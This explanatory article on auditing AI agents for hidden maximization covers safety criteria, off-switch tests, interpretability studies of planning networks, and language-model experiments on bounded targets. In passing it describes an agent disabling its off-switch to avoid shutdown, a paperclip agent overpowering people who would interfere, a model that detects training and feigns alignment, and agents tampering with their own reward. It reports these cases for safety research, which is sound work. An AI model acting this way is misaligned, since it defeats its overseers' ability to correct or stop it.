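The SatisfIA group first tried criteria based only on the next step, and designed two of them to prevent extreme actions. In one example, a robot has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. The first criterion penalized actions that moved the target away from the middle of the achievable range. A robot that minimized this penalty picked six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rested. The second criterion penalized large harvests, and the robot put off most of the work, then picked six apples on each of the last two days.

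A criterion that looks further ahead has to assume something about what the agent will do later, and this is where maximization can enter. The disordering potential that Dima and colleagues propose measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or wanted to. They define it as the entropy, or average unpredictability, of the sequence of future states under the policy that maximizes that entropy. In bits, the calculation is

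H(s) = log₂ Σₐ 2^H(s, a)

The disordering potential H(s, a) is the unpredictability of the next state after action a, plus the average H of the states it may lead to. A control room with eight switches, each leading to a different final state, has a potential of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If one of the switches instead opens a second panel with eight more, the potential is log₂ (7 + 8) = 3.9 bits, and the most disordering policy uses that switch eight times out of 15. An empty corridor with only one way forward has a potential of zero, so the criterion favours it.

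A planner that uses this criterion works out, for every state, how to cause as much disorder as possible. It doesn't carry out that plan, but the plan is easy to recover from the stored values, and a missing minus sign in the selection rule would make the agent prefer the control room. Errors in the world model are less dangerous here than when an agent maximizes a score. If the model wrongly predicts that a harmless room offers many ways to cause disorder, the agent avoids the room.

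Attainable utility preservation, another measure that Heitzig considers promising, contains many maximizers. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced it in *Conservative Agency* to discourage side effects. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns the best score it could achieve on each. An action's penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

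where Qᵢ is the optimal value for auxiliary goal i. Breaking a vase changes what the agent could achieve on every goal that involves the vase, so it incurs a penalty. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue most goals.

In the experiments, run in small grid worlds, the agent had 30 random auxiliary goals by default, though five were enough to prevent side effects. It learned the value of each auxiliary goal and of its main task with the maximizing update of Q-learning, so by default it ran 31 maximizations and acted on one.

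The other 30 can distort its behaviour too. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal earns one point for each step the agent stays on, and each later step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the optimal value is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. In the experiments, the agent without a world model failed the off-switch test for this reason. An agent with a model can do better by comparing what would happen if it did nothing for several steps after each action.

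According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), key limitations of the method are that it requires computing all these optimal values and lacks a principled way to set the penalty's weight. The paper replaces the optimal values with scoring functions of any kind, and adjusts the weight during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

Some criteria don't need a maximizer. Dima and colleagues also suggest measuring how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people. In the version for a single metric, an action that people take a third of the time gets no penalty. If people strip a neighbour's orchard one time in a million, the penalty for doing so is about 18 bits. To account for later steps, the agent only has to average over what it will actually do. The default policy has the same weaknesses as a quantilizer's base distribution.

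### Softening the choice

A safety criterion is also a proxy, and an agent that minimizes it strictly puts optimization pressure on it. An agent that strictly minimized disordering potential might wreck the control panel, since a broken panel offers fewer ways to cause disorder. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting any such criterion determine the action completely. They propose a softmin rule, which chooses each candidate action with a probability proportional to

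exp(−β × loss)

The loss is a weighted sum of the safety criteria, and the designer sets β. If two actions differ in loss by 1, the safer one is e^β times as likely to be chosen, or about 7.4 times for β = 2 and 22,000 times for β = 10. The rule limits how much the result of a maximizer inside a criterion can affect the choice, but it doesn't remove the maximizer.

The table shows the downside of this by comparing two cases, each with 1,000 candidate actions. In the first, the criterion mistakenly gives one harmful action a loss of 0 and the other 999 actions a loss of 1. In the second, it correctly gives 900 harmful actions a loss of 1 and 100 safe actions a loss of 0.

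| β | Chance of taking the one misjudged action | Chance of harm when the criterion is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.1% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 55% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.04% |
| Strict minimization | 100% | 0% |

A higher β suits a designer who trusts the criterion more and expects more harmful options, so no single value does well in every case. Heitzig and Potham describe the same trade-off for their measure of human power. A robot can go wrong by taking actions that are harmful according to the measure, or actions that only seem good because the measure or the model is wrong.

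A designer could avoid choosing β by setting a threshold on the safety criterion as well. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that human power never fall below its starting level, but they note that there may be no policy that satisfies this constraint. The designer would then have to find out whether the safety target is feasible, which is the same problem the original target posed.

### Goals that are too large

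All of this assumes that at least one way of reaching the target is acceptable. A commenter on the SatisfIA group's work objected that the main danger is conflicting goals, whether or not the agent maximizes. An agent that wants a few trillion paperclips, and no more, may still end up in deadly conflict with people. People would shut it down if they knew its goal, so the surest way to get the paperclips may be to make them unable to interfere.

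Part of this objection reintroduces maximization, because an agent that looks for the most certain way to reach its target is maximizing a probability. A satisficer can accept some risk of interference, and a reader of Armstrong's essay had argued in 2011 that a satisficer might make only modest demands, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But if people would stop every peaceful attempt to make a trillion paperclips, every policy that reaches the target involves overpowering them. Tie-break and softmin rules can't help in that case, because they only choose among policies that reach the target.

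Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and that targets alone don't make an agent safe. In his view, an AI system's goals come from the tasks people give it, so the conflict is ultimately between people. The system should refuse a task that is likely to interfere with what others want, and for the most powerful systems a human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury would reject almost every open-ended maximization goal and approve mostly limited ones.

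For the paperclip agent, this means that the agent or the jury would ask whether any policy that people would accept can make a trillion paperclips, rather than whether any policy at all can, and would refuse the task if no acceptable policy can. The answer depends on how well they judge what people would accept, and an agent with its own stake in the target is poorly suited to judge that.

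## Testing a design or a trained model for hidden maximization

After people approve a limited task, they still need a way to check that the agent carrying it out doesn't maximize. If the agent consists of separate components, an auditor can start with the code. For every maximum or minimum the agent computes, the auditor records the quantity being optimized, the set it is optimized over, and where the result goes. Minima are included because minimizing a score is the same as maximizing its negative.

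For a SatisfIA planner that uses disordering potential as a safety criterion, the list might begin like this.

| What the agent maximizes or minimizes | Over what set | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of apples | All policies | The target for each action and each later state |
| Disorder the agent could cause | All policies | The safety loss that affects which actions become candidates |
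| Probability of the freely chosen candidate | Mixtures that keep the average on target | How often the agent takes each candidate |

The apple calculation needs the closest examination, because it covers every available plan and its results affect every later action. The last calculation only adjusts probabilities.

Searching the code for "max" would miss some optimizers, such as a loop that repeats a yes-or-no feasibility test with higher and higher targets, or a call to outside pricing software. The designer may also have run an optimizer before deployment, for instance to pick the best of a thousand reference policies, so the auditor should ask where each fixed number and policy came from.

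The list shows which results could affect behaviour. To find out whether they do, the auditor has to run the agent.

### Raising the achievable maximum

One experiment makes better results possible without changing the target. Suppose a new auction service raises the house seller's best achievable average from $16,667 to $20,000. A seller with a fixed target of $15,000 has no reason to change plans. If the seller starts aiming for $18,000, the target probably depends on the maximum.

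An agent's average result can stay the same even when the intervals used to set its target change, as the apple-shopping robot shows. When the robot takes the bus and reaches the market, its target is 3.75 apples, and it buys either 3 or 6. Suppose the market also sells crates of 12. The market's interval widens from 3–6 to 3–12, and the bus's from 2–4 to 2–8. The original target of 2.5 is now a twelfth of the way up the bus's interval instead of a quarter. A twelfth of the way from 3 to 12 is also 3.75, so the target at the market stays the same.

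The robot can still mix 3 and 6 apples, buying 6 a quarter of the time, or mix 3 and 12, buying 12 one time in twelve. Both mixtures average 3.75 apples, but the standard deviation is 1.3 apples for the first and 2.5 for the second. The result depends on how the robot picks the larger purchase.

| Rule for picking the larger purchase | Chance of buying 6 | Chance of buying 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the target | 1/4 | 0 |
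| At random | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| Furthest above the target | 0 | 1/12 |

Buying a dozen apples would do no harm, but the same arithmetic applies to larger purchases. If the market sold 753 apples at a time, the robot could buy them one time in a thousand and otherwise buy 3. An auditor would have to watch about 3,000 visits to the market for a 95% chance of seeing this happen. The more extreme the option, the less often the robot needs to take it, so the worst actions are the hardest to catch by observation. The auditor should read the candidates and their probabilities from the robot's log instead of waiting to see a bad action.

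### Corrupting the estimate and enlarging the search

The auditor can also change a number inside the agent without changing the world. Suppose the market again sells only packs of three, and the auditor changes the robot's stored maximum for the market from 6 to 12. The robot boards the bus with a target a quarter of the way up the bus's interval, as before. On arrival it aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 12, which is 5.25, so it buys two packs 75% of the time. The trip now averages 3.5 apples instead of 2.5, which shows that the stored maximum affects behaviour.

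If the auditor had made the change before the planner's backward calculation, the bus's interval would have widened too, and the average would have stayed at 2.5. So a corruption test can miss a real influence when two errors cancel. It's worth changing one stored value at a time, in several places.

Understating the maximum tests whether an agent falls back on maximizing when its target looks infeasible. Suppose the house seller has a target of $15,000 and the auditor sets the estimated maximum to $14,000. If the agent responds by pursuing the highest average it can get, it has a maximizer as its fallback.

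Another experiment gives the agent more time or more plans to search. As in the earlier example with a thousand equally good plans, this should make little difference to an agent with a fixed target, but an agent whose target is 90% of the highest estimate will tend to choose plans that are overestimated by more. The auditor can also log how much of its search limit the agent uses. If half the plans are acceptable, an agent that stops at the first acceptable one examines two on average, whether its limit is 100 or 100,000. The experiment is informative only if the agent could reach its target with the original limit, because otherwise a satisficer would benefit from more search too.

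### After the target is met

An agent that has reached its target and still has time and resources may stop, keep raising its score, or keep checking that it succeeded. Raising the score suggests an ordinary maximizer, while repeated checking suggests an agent that maximizes its chance of success, like the one that keeps recounting its paperclips.

Agents also continue for reasons other than maximization. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language-model agents that keep searching a topic after they have found the key information. It attributes this to goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. To distinguish drift from maximization, the auditor can check whether the extra actions improve any plausible score. A maximizer's actions usually should, whereas a drifting agent may repeat the same search.

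Stopping early also doesn't prove that an agent is satisficing, since it may be unable to do better. *AlgoWorlds* (2026) gave seven leading language models problems that required finding the optimal decision. None found it more than 40% of the time, and the top two made feasible but suboptimal decisions in over half of the cases. Models often missed the optimum even when they had enough information to determine it. A useful control is to tell the same agent to maximize. If it then scores much higher, it didn't stop early just because it lacked ability.

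### Satisficers and capped maximizers

The table shows what to expect from four kinds of agent, assuming that the satisficers take the first acceptable option they find.

| Test | Satisficer, fixed target | Satisficer, 90% of the maximum | Capped maximizer | Ordinary maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the achievable maximum | No change | Aims higher | No change if it can already reach the cap | Pursues the new maximum |
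| Enlarge the search | No change | May aim higher | Looks for surer ways to reach the cap | Looks for higher scores |
| Allow spare time | Stops | Stops | Checks or protects its result | Keeps adding to its score |

A capped maximizer that is already certain of reaching its cap may look like a satisficer in all three tests. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a choice that the two would make differently. Suppose the target is nine paperclips, and the options are eight for certain or a coin flip for eighteen or none. The coin flip averages nine, so a satisficer that wants an expected nine has to take it. A capped maximizer takes the eight, because it counts the eighteen as nine and so values the coin flip at 4.5.

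Offering nine for certain against a 90% chance of ten is a less conclusive test, because a satisficer may also take the certain nine that a capped maximizer prefers. If the auditor shuffles the options before each trial and the satisficer takes whichever comes first, it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the certain nine 20 times in a row. But if its designer added a tie-break that favours certainty, it will pick the certain nine every time.

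These tests work because the auditor is checking for maximization of a specific score. Without one, an agent that holds a target steadily may still be maximizing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves that keeping an internal state near a set point is equivalent to maximizing a reward that is positive when the deviation shrinks and negative when it grows. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) expresses such a goal as maximizing an expected utility that falls with distance from the set point.

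The difference between satisficing and maximizing matters if small deviations from a target are acceptable. Suppose a heating system should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees, and the room is at 20.3. A satisficer does nothing. If the system spends a lot of electricity to bring the room to exactly 20, it is minimizing the deviation from 20. But a maximizer whose score is the same everywhere between 19 and 21 would also do nothing, as long as it was sure the temperature would stay in that range. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out particular scores, but not every score an agent might be maximizing.

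### Looking for search inside a trained network

A trained neural network has no separate feasibility module for an auditor to find. Training optimizes the network's parameters to reduce a loss, but the finished network may or may not search for anything when it runs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a network may do better across many situations if it searches for good answers instead of memorizing them. Researchers call a network that has learned to search this way a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to agree with the training loss on the training data, so the two may differ on other inputs.

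For example, one network might memorize the house seller's acceptance prices, while another learns to calculate them from the possible offers. They behave identically until the offers change. Suppose the $18,000 offers rise to $30,000 and both networks are given this information. On day two, the first network still accepts $15,000, but the second refuses it because waiting for the last day is now worth $19,000 on average.

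Behavioural tests like this are weaker evidence if the network can recognize them. A model that has its own objective and can detect that it is in training may behave as if it were aligned, so that training doesn't change that objective. Researchers therefore also examine what happens inside networks.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero with its ordinary search program removed. The remaining network, which proposes moves, still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each had a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves.

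The team ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its internal activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered board. When they did this in a middle layer, at the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the alteration, had an average effect of 0.55. Blocking a single connection between the landing squares of the third and first moves also had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

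Jenner and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple model used to read information from a network's internal activity. It predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network. This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult positions. But the team followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, which a maximizer would have to do.

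*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors, roughly the network's default estimates of which moves are good, can override its look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a search and still not play the move that the search ranks highest, so finding a search doesn't establish what determines the network's behaviour.

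### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in world model. Its levels had four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid.

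The team trained probes to predict, for every square, how the agent would next enter it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed recognizable routes. In some levels the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it didn't work and replace it with a longer one. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its internal plans became more accurate.

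To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. The team altered its internal activity to represent the long one instead, using directions that the probes had learned. Changing the final layer's activity made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% with random directions. It made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1%.

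*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network builds its plans. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Where a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over.

This is good evidence of planning but weaker evidence of maximization. A search that spreads outward one square at a time tends to find short routes first, so it could favor them without comparing lengths. Improvement with extra thinking time is also ambiguous, because the time helps both an agent that hasn't yet found a workable plan and one that is looking for the best plan. An auditor could wait until the network represents a complete solution and then check whether it keeps replacing that solution with shorter ones.

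The evidence for language models covers much simpler planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on tasks such as choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. The paper argues that to claim a model plans, one must show that its representation of the later word causes the model to produce that word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. But a model that plans a later word isn't necessarily maximizing a score for outcomes in the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to an agent.

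An auditor might use these methods to run the corruption test on a network. The auditor would train a probe to find an estimate of the highest achievable score, alter that estimate, and see whether the network's behaviour changes. The chess and Sokoban experiments looked for future moves, so they don't show whether such an estimate exists.

### Language models with bounded targets

Researchers can also give a language model a target and test whether the model keeps to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in *BioBlue*. At each step the model chose how much to consume. Consumption raised an internal level, which also changed at random. The model earned a point per unit consumed, but lost ten points per unit of deviation whenever the level was more than ten units from its target. Each model played ten games of 100 steps, with the full history of earlier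 steps in its prompt.

Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then drove one far above its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of one resource by five units at most steps. It consumed 325 units at step 99, and the level finished 10,978 above a target of 100.

Another task offered two resources with diminishing returns and a limit of ten units per step. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku initially split its harvest between them, then took all ten units from the first resource for the rest of the game. By the last step, ten more units of that resource earned about 0.9 points, while ten units of the other would have earned about 6.3. Telling the models to balance the resources helped but didn't eliminate the failures.

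The models were not maximizing the reward they received, although their consumption does look like that of a runaway optimizer, the comparison Pihlakas and Kuriakose make. At step 99, GPT-4o mini gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for deviating from the target. The models were prompted to "optimise for the best rewards", and a competent maximizer would have stayed near the target. These games therefore show that the models sometimes failed to hold a bounded target, but not that they contained a hidden maximizer of the given score.

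The models may instead have copied the pattern of their own recent actions. After choosing 15, 20, 25 and 30, a model may choose 35 regardless of its instructions. An auditor could test this by restarting the game from the same state without the history. If consumption returned to normal, copying would be the more likely cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider this explanation and several others, but don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

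They report selected games and no overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, explains why averages can mislead. If a model runs away on one resource in half the games and on the other resource in the rest, the averages make the two look balanced. Averages can also mislead because the failures start at different steps. An auditor should therefore read individual games, but would still need to count the failures to know how common they are.

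Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a stock-trading simulation and found that they held to an assigned goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But they often drifted from the goal when given a history in which a weaker agent had done so. This makes the copying explanation more plausible, but the assigned goal was to maximize profit, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models hold a bounded target.

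An experiment with small trained agents shows how easily an auditor could mistake a failure to learn for maximization. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) rewarded agents for relieving three simulated needs as well as for completing a task, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The total reward for relieving needs was capped at 0.75. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs, which let them tamper with their own reward. Of 80 training runs on the key-and-door task, 71 produced an agent that solved it when the reset was absent, but only 2 did when it was present.

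The agents with the reset action had not found a way to maximize their reward without doing the task. Metoyer calculated that an agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75 in total, while one that resets its needs once or twice and also finishes earns at least 1.46 on every layout tested. The agents with the reset action kept choosing almost at random. In another set of runs, deducting 0.1 points per reset was enough for every agent to learn the task, which a competent maximizer would have finished without the deduction.
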